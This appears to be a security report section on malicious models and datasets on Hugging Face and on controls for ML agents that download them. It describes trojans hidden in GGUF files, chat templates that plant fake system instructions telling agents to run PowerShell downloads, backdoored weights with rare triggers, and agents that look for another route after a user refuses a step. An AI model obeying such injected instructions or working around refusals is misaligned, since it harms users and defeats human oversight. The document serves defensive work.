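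Known detection times range from hours to more than a year. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a file that gave an attacker control of any computer that loaded it. The file had been on Hugging Face for three days and had 108 downloads. At 10.2 kB, it was far too small to be a language model, but every scanner had either reported no issue or not yet processed it. Hugging Face removed the model within two days of the report, according to *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026).

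A model that a scanner flags is not always removed quickly. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository whose pickle files searched the computer for sensitive data and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had already flagged it as unsafe, but anyone could still download it when Ali reported it on 5 May. The scan would not have protected an agent that ignored the flag.

The longest detection times were for web pages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* reports that the security firm Aikido found 42 phishing pages among Hugging Face's Spaces in October 2026, 23 of which were more than a year old.

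The table also includes five models that Düzgün exposed in November 2026 in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026). Some of their dates come from Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026).

| Repositories | Uploaded | Detected | Removed or disabled | Downloads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False Qwen2 model | Three days before detection | Date not published | Within two days of the report | 108 |
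| `cgruzicka/test-lora-weights` | Not published | By 5 May 2026 | Still online when reported | Not published |
| Six `anthfu` models | 24 April 2026 | May 2026 | Not published | Not published |
| False Privacy Filter | About a day before detection | 7 May 2026 | May 2026 | About 244,000, probably inflated |
| 42 phishing pages | From April 2025 | 16 October 2026 | By 29 October 2026 | No visitor data |
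| Three `timdedid` models | 21 and 22 November 2026 | 26 November 2026 | By 28 November 2026 | 482 by 27 November |
| Two `Mir2k` models | 22 and 24 November 2026 | 26 November 2026 | By 28 November 2026 | 1,946 by 27 November |
| 13 repositories linked to the agent ARTEX | 24 November 2026 | 24 November 2026 | 24 November 2026 | No known victim |

Most of the models in the table were online for less than a week before someone detected them, but the table can include only detected cases. The model entries all involve harmful code or templates rather than backdoored weights or poisoned datasets, so nobody knows how long it usually takes to detect the faults where the review window matters most.

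Attackers can also re-upload malicious code after a hub removes it. TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware* describes a campaign that stored a malicious phone app on Hugging Face and made more than 6,000 changes to its repository in under a month. After the takedown, a new repository appeared with the same malicious code under another name.

### The Malspark scan

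On 26 November 2026, Düzgün's security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Faisal reports that 226,310 of them contained GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights in total. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that the scan examined 572,184 chat templates. 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, can check a file remotely by reading only its beginning and end. Scanning the whole hub this way transfers much less data than downloading it.

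The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The title of Düzgün's report calls these downloads "2400+ Victims", but Düzgün explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Cornelißen (2026) notes this contradiction in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* and adds that nobody knows how many computers were infected.

The account `Mir2k` had published two "uncensored" models with a Windows trojan attached to the end of each file. A GGUF file's header gives the position of every block of weights, and programs such as `llama.cpp` ignore anything after the last block, so the models worked normally. One copy of the trojan had half a megabyte of filler after it, which would defeat a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes. The other copy was compressed so that it no longer looked like a program. The safetensors loader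 would have rejected such a file because it allows no bytes outside the declared arrays.

The trojan did nothing on its own. On 26 November, `Mir2k` rewrote both models' chat templates so that every answer began with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command-line program. If the user copied and ran the command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. The first version of the command looked for the file in one fixed location, and a second version about nine hours later searched all the user's folders. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and the webcam, and use idle computers to mine the cryptocurrency Monero.

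Because of this delay, someone who read the first model's template on 23 November would have found nothing wrong with it. Pinning that version would have kept the later command out, but the trojan would still have been in the file.

The account `timdedid` targeted agents directly. It published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model with a malicious template. When the user's latest message contained "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction for an agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script. The attack works only if the model obeys and the agent has permission to run the command. An ML agent that runs on a commercial model and only trains one of these checkpoints would probably not give the checkpoint access to PowerShell, so the attack would fail.

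ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files. File size may be one reason, since Cornelißen notes that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. One of the two models from `Mir2k` has nine billion weights, which would take up about 4.5 GB even at four bits each.

Downloads continued after Düzgün published the warning. Faisal cites a count of 2,807 on 28 November, 379 more than the day before, though some of these may have been researchers collecting evidence. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by then, but a copy of one `timdedid` model was still on Ollama, another site for sharing models, on 29 November. The copy had been downloaded 173 times, and Cornelißen confirmed that its hash matched the malicious file's.

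Five repositories out of 3,273,389 is about one in 655,000. An agent that made 1,825 random picks a year would have about a 0.3% chance of choosing at least one of the five. The invented rate of one in a thousand used earlier gave 84%. But agents do not pick at random. The scan looked for harmful templates and hidden data in model files, but did not test weights for backdoors or examine datasets. It also missed anything Hugging Face had already removed, such as the 13 repositories from 24 November.

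All five models were less than a week old. If such attacks usually lasted for months, a scan of the whole hub should have found some older ones. Their absence may mean that other people were finding them quickly, or that the technique was new to real attacks. The second explanation seems more likely, because Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attack that combined a hidden program with a template armed days later.

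### An illustrative model of spread

The following calculation uses invented values to show how the two lengths of time interact. Suppose it takes seven days to detect a compromised model, each training run takes ten hours, and other agents start building on every new model as soon as it appears. Seven days are 168 hours, enough for 16 complete generations of derived models in sequence. If each compromised model passes its fault to *r* new models on average, the total, including the first, is

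1 + r + r² + … + r¹⁶ = (r¹⁷ − 1) / (r − 1)

The total stays near 2 with r = 0.5 and reaches about 106 with r = 1.2. The table covers different detection times and times per generation. Each 34-hour generation consists of a ten-hour run and a 24-hour wait before publication.

| Detection time | Time per generation | Complete generations | Total at r = 0.5 | Total at r = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
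| 1 day | 10 hours | 2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 7 days | 10 hours | 16 | 2.0 | 106 |
| 7 days | 34 hours | 4 | 1.9 | 7.4 |
| 14 days | 10 hours | 33 | 2.0 | 2,456 |
| 14 days | 34 hours | 9 | 2.0 | 26 |

Timing hardly matters when *r* is 0.5, because the spread dies out anyway. When *r* is 1.2, waiting one day per generation cuts the seven-day total from 106 to about 7, even if nobody finds anything wrong. A reviewer who catches a share *c* of the compromised models also lowers *r* to r(1 − c). To bring *r* from 1.2 to below 1, reviewers would have to catch more than one in six compromised models.

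Sixteen generations is a maximum, since it normally takes time for somebody to find and choose a new model. On the other hand, the formula counts no spread after detection, although removing the original model leaves its derived models online. A constant *r* is also unrealistic over long periods. With detection after 30 days, it gives about three million compromised models, nearly as many as the hub contains.

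In the best available count, Nguyen and colleagues found 419 tagged fine-tunes of 16,977 flagged models, or about 0.025 per model, which is far below either value of *r*. That would suggest almost no spread, but it doesn't establish the rate for agents.

Most of the flagged models had no recorded fine-tunes. The 136 that did had about three each, so the average across all flagged models depends mostly on how many unpopular models are in the list. Agents that choose models by downloads or scores would avoid the unpopular ones. The count also does not separate models made by agents from models made by people.

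The 0.025 figure could also be too high, because the 419 accumulated over an unknown period, not within a week of each parent's upload. To estimate *r* for agents, researchers would need to know which models agents made, when the agents published them, and whether the fault survived each round of training.

### How much work reviewers can handle

The experience of software companies suggests that it would be difficult for people to review more models as agents produce more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review) from January 2024 to April 2026.

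Output per developer roughly doubled after ten months. The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

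Although the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell, their number must have grown about 1.7 times, because the total grew 3.1 times. The number of reviewers grew slightly less than 1.7 times, so each reviewer commented on at least as many pull requests as before, on average. They still could not keep up with the additional changes, and the number of pull requests with no human review grew about ninefold.

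The company's code did not become obviously worse. Developers accepted and reversed changes at about the same rates as before, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss security incidents and faults that take longer to appear. The company paid for unlimited AI tools and had many new code repositories, so its output may have grown more than most companies' would.

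### How often people approve without checking

An agent can also ask for permission while it works. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. However, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

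Anthropic sells the product it tested, so it had a commercial reason to want this result. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than on their own computers. Still, the gap is very large, and the fall from 17% to 5% fits other accounts of what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval could come from habit or a need to keep work moving, as well as from growing trust.

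A catch rate of 13.6% is just under the one in six that would stop the spread in the illustrative model. It would lower *r* from 1.2 to about 1.04 and the seven-day total from 106 to 23. This compares only the sizes of the two rates, because the testers judged commands, and a poisoned model is much harder to recognise than a clearly dangerous command.

People also approve bad actions because the request contains too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had set the agent to proceed without asking and 31 with an uninformative request. The paper's example of an uninformative request is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but can run anything in the script. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*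 (2026) found that most products show users a single line of raw command text like this.

### What carries over from code to models

The capacity problem probably applies to models too, because agents can produce them faster than people can examine them. Hugging Face receives nearly 4,000 models every day, and spending only ten minutes on each would take about 83 reviewers working eight hours.

Reviewing a model is also harder than reviewing code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request in April 2026 had 61 changed lines, which a colleague can read. Nobody can review a model's weights by reading them. A person can read a dataset, but at ten seconds per row, 20,000 examples would take about 56 hours, more than five times as long as the ten-hour training run.

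The company's stable rate of reversed changes provides little reassurance about backdoors, because developers reverse a change when they notice that something is broken, and few would notice a backdoor.

Approval habits probably carry over too. Someone who approves a request to run `python train.py` may never learn which dataset the agent chose, because the command does not show what the script will download. Refusing may not help either. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents looked for another route after a refusal, so an agent barred from loading one dataset might switch to an equally doubtful copy.

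Choosing artifacts involves fewer decisions than running commands, which makes human review easier. An agent may issue hundreds of commands in a session but choose only a checkpoint, three datasets and an adapter. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users evidently pay more attention to a plan than to each command in a long series, although many of those who rejected plans may have wanted a different approach. A plan that named the artifacts and their publishers would at least give users something to check.

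### The case that agents improve detection

The automation that shortens the review window can also speed up detection. Aikido's malware scanner flagged one suspicious file, and an AI agent then helped find the 42 phishing pages. Most of them had been online for over a year before Aikido looked. By 29 October, 13 days after Aikido reported them to Hugging Face, none was publicly available.

The Malspark scan and Splunk's automated inspection of GGUF templates both covered far more files than people could have opened by hand. Software can also repeat such scans every day. An agent that trains models could check its own downloads, and could read all 20,000 rows of a dataset where a person would read 20.

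This works best for faults that a program can recognise. A template that orders an agent to download a script is easy to identify once somebody looks, while existing scanners for backdoored weights work only on some kinds of backdoor. Even for code, scanners can lag behind attackers. ReversingLabs found malicious pickle files that PickleScan could not scan properly because they were broken, and the false Qwen2 model used an old file format to evade scanning. Faster scanning with the same tools would not have caught either.

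A second objection is that agents cannot reduce human review that developers were not doing anyway. The code that Nguyen and colleagues studied lacks publisher and hash checks, which probably reflects how people worked before they delegated model training to agents. If developers rarely checked what they downloaded, they did not use the full two weeks they had for review.

This objection is largely right, but slow work also protected developers who checked nothing. A developer who took a month to try a new malicious model would often have found that it had already been removed. An agent that starts within hours of an upload loses this accidental protection, which is why some security teams propose waiting periods.

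Attackers may also adapt to faster detection. According to TechRadar, the group behind the false Roblox pages worked in waves, creating more than 1,500 repositories in 11 hours on 29 and 30 November. JFrog's researchers believe the attackers expected each wave to survive for only a couple of days and prepared the next one in advance. An agent that searches the hub every day could find a malicious repository in that time.

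## Controls for each step of the pipeline

People who run an ML agent can add controls at every step, from choosing an artifact to publishing the finished model, but researchers have tested few of these controls directly. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against AI agents and found 660 cases in which a source matched a safeguard to an attack. The sources had tested only 278 of these matches, and the review rated the protection as strong in 32 of those 278 (11.5%). The ratings are rough, since the two people who classified the safeguards agreed on a safeguard's type only 69% of the time before discussing it. The review also covers many attacks unrelated to training models. The evidence for most of the controls below is how they work and what they would have done in past incidents.

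### Choosing: approved publishers

The simplest control is to let the agent download only from a list of approved accounts. Such a list would have excluded the fake Privacy Filter repository, regardless of its downloads and likes. Most derived models are built from a small number of base models, so a list of a few dozen companies and research groups would still give the agent plenty of starting points.

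Limiting the agent to a list also rules out good models from little-known developers. lxyuan's DistilBERT classifier and the Dolphin model are both popular, but neither has a well-known institution behind it. An agent with the medical-questions goal might find only general-purpose models on its list and so need more training data.

A list of approved sources does not help if an attacker takes over an approved account or registers the name of a deleted one. It also does not prevent honest mistakes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrongly trained on a BFCL split from the benchmark's own dataset, which most lists would have included.

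The list works best when a program between the agent and the hub enforces it by refusing any address not on the list throughout the run. An instruction in the prompt is less reliable because it can drop out of the model's context during a long run, as the rule about the OpenAI key apparently did in PostTrainBench. A stricter version copies approved artifacts to the company's own storage and blocks the hub completely. This also protects against later changes to the artifacts on the hub, but someone needs to keep the copies current.

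### Choosing: a waiting period

A waiting period makes the agent ignore an artifact until it has been public for a set time. This sets a minimum for *a*, the artifact's age when the agent picks it, in the condition *a* + *w* ≥ *D*. If a warning appears after five days, a seven-day minimum is enough even for an agent that publishes ten hours after choosing.

The rule of waiting before using a new release comes from software packages. An attacker who breaks into a maintainer's account can publish a malicious version, and automatic update tools may install it before anyone has looked at it. In November 2025, the software engineer William Woodruff proposed "dependency cooldowns", which delay the installation of new versions. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined had a window of opportunity of less than a week. Waiting seven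 days would have kept most of them from reaching users.

In a June 2026 talk, *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages*, a security engineer at Semgrep presented a similar list (Dreizler, 2026). Three of its ten attacks date from 2026, after Woodruff's post.

| Approximate window | Attacks |
| --- | --- |
| Less than five hours | TanStack (30 minutes), LiteLLM (40 minutes), Chalk and debug (2 hours), axios (3 hours), Nx (4 hours) |
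| One to three days | tj-actions (1 day), Shai-Hulud (1 day), Shai-Hulud 2.0 (3 days) |
| More than a month | xz-utils (5 weeks), polyfill.io (4 months) |

A 12-hour wait would have stopped five of these attacks. A seven-day wait would have stopped eight, and a 30-day wait no more than that. But these attacks are famous, and people may have found them quickly because the packages were popular. A malicious version of an obscure package could go unnoticed for much longer. Schneider notes in *Dependency cooldowns* that the Nx attack lasted only four to five hours but stole secrets from thousands of developers.

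The known cases on Hugging Face fit a seven-day rule fairly well. Five of the six uploaders of malicious models with known dates had their repositories exposed within a week. The sixth, `anthfu`, had copies online for about two weeks. A three-day rule would have allowed the oldest `timdedid` model, and a seven-day rule would only just have blocked it. That model turned seven days old on 28 November 2026, and Hugging Face had disabled it by that day.

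### How package managers adopted the rule

Package managers, which download and install software packages, added waiting periods quickly. Nesbitt counts five JavaScript package managers that added one within six months. The table lists some of the dates and waiting-period lengths from Nesbitt's survey.

| Tool | Waiting period available | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pnpm and Yarn (JavaScript) | September 2025 | User's choice |
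| Bun (JavaScript) | October 2025 | User's choice |
| uv (Python) | December 2025 | User's choice |
| npm (JavaScript) | February 2026 | User's choice |
| Bundler (Ruby) | June 2026 | User's choice |
| Dependabot (automatic updates on GitHub) | July 2025 | Three days unless the user changes it |
| Snyk (automatic updates) | Date not given | 21 days, fixed |
| VS Code (automatic updates of extensions) | Date not given | Two hours unless the user changes it |

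Few projects used the option while it was voluntary. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects with a Dependabot configuration (9.2%) had adopted a waiting period between July 2025 and April 2026. Most adopters chose one general delay, usually seven days, and ignored the finer settings. Of 75 adoptions for security reasons alone, 43 followed a warning from a tool that checks configurations. The study did not measure whether the delay stopped any attacks.

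GitHub has since made a three-day waiting period the default, as a compromise between safety and speed. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 well-known incidents from 2018 to 2026, in which a waiting period could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious versions.

An ML agent also installs Python packages, so these settings already protect part of its work. They don't cover models and datasets, which it downloads with other tools. Hugging Face does not seem to offer an equivalent setting, but an operator could write a small program that checks the age of each model or dataset before the agent downloads it.

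A program that enforces a waiting period has to count from the date the code or model became public. Nesbitt describes a case in which Dependabot counts from the date of a code change instead of its release, so code written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day check. Similarly, the owner of a repository on a model hub could keep it private for a month before making it public. The waiting period should also apply to each new version. `Mir2k`'s first model was four days old when its chat template became malicious, so a three-day rule that checked only the repository's age would have accepted the malicious version that day.

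The setting also has to apply to everything the agent does. Paterson points out in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that a single `pip install` outside a project bypasses the delay in that project's configuration. Dreizler put a one-week rule in the instruction file that Semgrep's coding agents read, and also recommends global settings on each computer. An agent can forget the instruction, but it would have to override the global setting to avoid the delay.

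### Objections to waiting

The first drawback of waiting to install updates is that it delays fixes for known security holes. The blogger insanitybit (2025) raises this objection in *on dependency cooldowns* and also doubts that waiting is effective. Willison (2025) supports waiting but acknowledges this drawback.

Most tools that delay new releases make exceptions for security fixes. Dependabot's security updates skip the wait, and Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts it when the installed version has a published warning. Exceptions work less well for models because there is no comparable list of which new versions fix which faults. However, a delay also does less harm with models, since an agent that has to wait a week for a new checkpoint can usually just train on a slightly weaker one. The PostTrainBench agents mostly used established datasets anyway.

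Paterson's main objection is that people who wait rely on others to install the malicious version first. He considers this neither sensible nor moral as a rule for everyone. A simple formula shows what would happen if everyone did wait. Let *s* be the time that scanners and researchers need to find a fault, *t* the time until the first user installs it, and *u* the time that user needs to notice. Then

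D = min(s, t + u)

If everyone waits *T* days, *t* is at least *T*, so users cannot give a warning before the wait ends. The rule then protects people only if *s* is less than *T*. This was often true on Hugging Face, where Düzgün found the five malicious models by scanning files and JFrog identified the ARTEX repositories the day they were uploaded. Neither discovery required a victim, and Paterson himself notes that a delay gives automated scanners more time. But if only users would notice a fault, a universal wait would just delay its discovery.

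Paterson would have the registry hold every new release for a few days before distributing it. During that time scanners could examine it, volunteers could try it, and the registry could notify the maintainers, who in most of these attacks had not authorised a release. Debian, a version of Linux, already holds packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing edition, and the Ruby server gem.coop offers a 48-hour delay. Hugging Face receives nearly 4,000 new models a day, so a seven-day queue would hold about 28,000, and only software could check that many. The delay would protect every agent without any configuration, but honest uploaders would also have to wait.

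Dormant backdoors are the most serious objection to waiting periods for models. GitHub writes that a waiting period does little against a planted backdoor that stays inactive. In a comment published by ReversingLabs, Vishal Agarwal expects patient attackers to delay the harmful action until the wait is over. If nobody tests the weights, a backdoored checkpoint may be just as dangerous after a year as on its first day. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* makes a similar point about unintentional security holes, which can stay in a package for any length of time.

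The only good response to this is to use other controls for backdoors. A week's wait is still worthwhile because it has little downside for an agent and would have avoided most of the known malicious repositories.

### Fetching: pinning and checksums

Pinning protects an agent from later changes, such as `Mir2k`'s rewritten chat template. It also protects against an attacker who registers a deleted account name. The attacker's repository would not contain a version with the old hash, so the download would fail.

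The main drawback of pinning is that corrections no longer arrive automatically, so someone has to review and change the pinned version. If a repository's `config.json` takes its Python code from another repository, the operator has to pin that one as well. Pinning doesn't help if the chosen version is already malicious, or if a script in it fetches commands from another site, as the script in the fake Privacy Filter did.

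A checksum is a hash of a file's contents. The agent computes it after the download and compares it with the expected value to detect a damaged or altered file. But if the expected value comes from the same page as the file, an attacker who controls the page can change both. The operator should therefore keep the expected value from an earlier, trusted download or get it through another channel.

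### Fetching: signatures

A digital signature connects a file's hash to a publisher. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes a model-signing specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. The user's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature.

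The publisher can sign with a long-lived secret key or use Sigstore, a public signing service. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains that a publisher using Sigstore logs in through an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate. A public log then records the signature, so users can check it without managing a collection of keys. The log identifies the signer but not the site that distributed the file, so a copy on another hub can also have a valid signature.

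A signature shows who published a file and that no one altered it on the way to the user, which is the main concern of *Sentry* (2025). It does not show that the file is safe. The attackers behind `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` could have signed their files with their own account, and the signature would have been valid. Only a rule that accepts no signature but OpenAI's would have rejected the files. Even that rule fails if someone gets into the publisher's build system. ReversingLabs reports that the malicious TanStack packages carried valid proof of their origin.

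Signing also has to cover the whole repository. Arif and colleagues write that publishers often sign only the weights, leaving templates and wrapper programs unsigned. Signing and checking the complete release would have prevented their attack, but this practice is rare on open hubs.

Every derived model needs a new hash and signature, because fine-tuning and quantization change the files. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that this repeated hashing becomes a burden for models of a terabyte or more. At one gigabyte a second, hashing the weights of a smaller model such as Qwen3-8B would take only about 16 seconds.

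### A quantized copy and its signed source

A company may sign its full-precision weights while most people run someone else's quantized copy. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether a third party could prove that such a copy comes from the original. They write the quantized file as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Here *W* is the full-precision weights, and θ is the recipe, which sets how many bits each part of the model gets. *C* is the calibration data used to find which weights matter most, *M* is the tokenizer, template and metadata, and *E* is the software and hardware used for the conversion. Anyone with all of these could repeat the conversion and compare hashes.

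Liu and Tsai took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and excluded two that had no model file. None of the remaining 198 recorded everything needed to reproduce their files, partly because the GGUF format has no field for *E*. Someone might still be able to reproduce the files despite the missing records.

The researchers then tried to reproduce eight quantized files from four repositories, but the model cards did not give enough information. After they added the missing recipe details and the right compiler setting for rounding, seven of the eight files were identical on ordinary x86 processors and five on Arm processors. A single compiler setting also removed the differences between the platforms they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Hugging Face and the makers of quantization software could therefore make many copies checkable without much technical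 difficulty.

Such a check would reveal a backdoor added during quantization, but not one already in *W*, because converting the same backdoored weights correctly gives the same file every time.

### Loading: safe formats and a machine without secrets

The most useful rules against harmful code are to load weights only from safetensors files, leave `trust_remote_code` off and keep PyTorch's restricted loader on. Under these rules, models with new designs or old formats may not load, though PickleBall-style loaders can reduce the number of harmless pickle models excluded. When the agent gets an error, it should choose another model or ask a person, and the operator can lock the settings so that the agent can't change them.

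A sandbox limits the damage if something malicious still runs, but Truong-Le and colleagues stress that it doesn't keep malicious content away from an agent. The possible damage depends largely on which credentials and connections are inside the sandbox.

An operator could divide the work among three machines. The first downloads artifacts and has no secrets. The second loads them and trains the model, with no outgoing internet connection and no hub token. The third has the token and uploads the finished files without opening them. If the agent needs a commercial language model, a separate program can hold the access key and forward the requests. A password stealer on the training machine would then find little to steal and have no way to send it out.

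This arrangement takes time to set up, and an agent that can't search the web from its training machine may be slower to fix errors. Sandboxes can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a flaw in a package server. Even a working sandbox doesn't prevent an agent from fine-tuning a backdoored model.

### Training: checks on the data

Banerjee and Aarne divide data auditing into filters for poisoned content and records of where the data came from, and they consider both underdeveloped. An agent can still do some useful checks with little effort.

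One control is to compare a copied dataset with the original. Suppose someone republishes a well-known dataset of 20,000 rows with 250 poisoned rows added. A program that removes every row also found in the original would leave those 250, which a person could read in about 42 minutes at ten seconds a row. The check needs a trusted copy of the original, and it fails if the attacker has reworded every row.

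An agent can also search its training data for benchmark questions, including close paraphrases, and discard the matches. This catches accidental inclusion of test questions, the most common unintended fault. The agent should compare the text itself, because labels and function names can be misleading.

Filters rarely catch well-written poisoned training data or generated data that passes on a hidden trait. For generated data, the best precaution is to generate it with a model that comes from a trusted publisher and belongs to a different family from the model being fine-tuned.

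### Evaluating: comparison with the original model

A benchmark covers only what the agent was trying to improve, so the operator can also give the new model and the base model the same few hundred prompts on unrelated subjects and compare their answers. For example, a model trained on medical questions should not start recommending a restaurant chain in answers about programming.

This comparison can find behaviour that appears without a special trigger. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, training one attacked model on code made it advertise in 11.3% of its answers. With 20 independent prompts, the chance of seeing at least one advertisement is

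1 − (1 − 0.113)²⁰ ≈ 0.91

or 91%. The same test can show that ordinary fine-tuning has weakened the model's safeguards.

The comparison must use the original company's model. If the agent started from a stranger's fine-tune with a hidden bias, comparing the new model only with that fine-tune may not reveal the bias, because both have it. Testing the model on new questions in the style of the benchmark also helps, because a model that scores much lower on them than on the published questions has probably memorised some answers.

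This check takes a few minutes of computing and some time to read the differences. It will usually miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, and backdoor scanners find only some of the backdoors it misses.

### Publishing: a lineage record for recall

A lineage record lists what went into a model. For a fine-tuned model, it should contain the hashes of the parent checkpoint and of every dataset and adapter, the training code and settings, and the name of any model that generated data. For a quantized copy, it should contain the inputs that Liu and Tsai list. An agent can write the record automatically because it has just downloaded all these files.

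The record helps the hub respond to faults found later, but doesn't prevent them by itself. When someone finds a fault, the hub can look up every model whose record contains the bad hash, then every model built on those, and warn the owners. Without the record, removing a repository leaves the models built on it online and mostly unidentified. The record can also limit the warning, since models that used an earlier, clean version don't need to be withdrawn.

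This kind of recovery has received little attention. Of the 452 safeguards in Truong-Le and colleagues' review, only two (0.4%) were for recovery after an attack, and another 14 (3.1%) repaired compromised systems.

A dishonest uploader can leave a parent model out of the record. A signature on the record shows who made the claim but not whether it is true. Repeating the conversion can confirm a quantized copy's record, as Liu and Tsai showed, but repeating a fine-tuning run takes much more compute and may not produce exactly the same weights. Comparing weights can expose some false claims about a parent model.

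### Where to put human approval

If a person can check each run only once, the best time is usually just before the agent publishes the model. By then, the reviewer can see every artifact the agent used and how the new model behaves. A faulty model is also still in one place, because other people and agents can't copy it until it is published.

This is true only if harmful code can do little damage before the check. If the agent works on a machine with passwords and access to company systems, the check should come before it loads the first artifact, because nobody can undo a theft at the end of the run. With a proper sandbox, the operator can leave that step to software.

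Asking for approval at every step may catch fewer dangerous actions than asking less often. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused dangerous commands less often as the requests accumulated. A reviewer with half an hour for a run also has only 18 seconds for each decision if there are 100 of them. Truong-Le and colleagues add that an agent can split a dangerous action into several steps that each look harmless.

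The reviewer needs a short page with each artifact's publisher, age and hash, any scanner warnings, any safety settings the agent changed, and the differences from the original model. A program should compile this page from the run's logs, because the agent could omit a problem or explain it away in its own summary, even without intending to mislead anyone.

### The controls against the four kinds of fault

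The entries in this table are judgements from the evidence above, because no study has compared all these controls on the same attacks.

| Control | Harmful code | Altered weights | Poisoned data | Unintended fault | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved publishers | Stops most imitations | Stops most strangers' models | Stops most strangers' datasets | Little effect | Fewer artifacts to choose from |
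| Seven-day wait | Stops most known cases | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | New releases arrive late |
| Pinning and checksums | Stop later changes | Stop later changes | Stop later changes | Stop later mistakes, but also corrections | Manual updates |
| Signature from an expected publisher | Stops imitations and altered files | Stops imitations and altered files | Stops imitations and altered files | No effect | Few publishers sign |
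| Safe formats, no remote code | Stop most attacks during loading | No effect | No effect | Stop some careless code | Some models won't load |
| Sandbox without credentials | Limits damage | No effect | No effect | Limits damage from careless code | Setup and slower repairs |
| Checks on data | Little effect | No effect | Find crude poison and altered copies | Find leaked test questions | Computing and reading time |
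| Comparison with the original model | No effect | Finds behaviour without a trigger | Finds behaviour without a trigger | Finds lost safeguards and memorised answers | Extra tests |
| Approval before publication | Too late for theft | May catch a doubtful source | May catch a doubtful source | May catch visible mistakes | Staff time |
| Lineage record | Helps recall | Helps recall | Helps recall | Helps recall | Little |

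### Example: a copied repository with a malicious script

Suppose an agent looks for a tool that removes personal information and finds a repository like the fake Privacy Filter. The repository is a day old, is first on the trending list and has a good model card.

An approved-publisher list rejects a malicious repository that impersonates OpenAI, because the account is not OpenAI's. A seven-day wait before using new repositories also rejects it, and the repository will probably be gone before the week is over. If the operator uses neither control, pinning the model to a specific version gives no protection, because the first version is already malicious. A signature check helps only if it requires OpenAI's signature.

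If the agent follows the model card's setup instructions, it runs the script. The script can't download the password stealer if the training machine has no internet connection, and there would be little to steal if the machine holds no credentials. Tests of the finished model show nothing unusual if the weights are a genuine copy. A reviewer might notice the account name before publication, but on an unprotected machine the script would have finished long before then.

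Several cheap controls would each have stopped this attack, so an operator who forgets one of them still has a good chance.

### Example: a high-ranking model with a backdoor

Suppose the agent finds a two-month-old medical fine-tune that has a valid signature, uses safetensors files for its weights and ranks near the top of a leaderboard. An attacker has trained it to recommend a certain drug when a question contains a rare phrase.

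A model with a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase can pass the waiting period, the checksum and the signature check, load without running any code, and get an excellent benchmark score. Fine-tuning it on clean data may weaken the backdoor, but the agent has no way to know whether it did. A comparison with the original base model would almost certainly miss the rare phrase. A backdoor scanner might find it, especially if the phrase always triggers the same answer.

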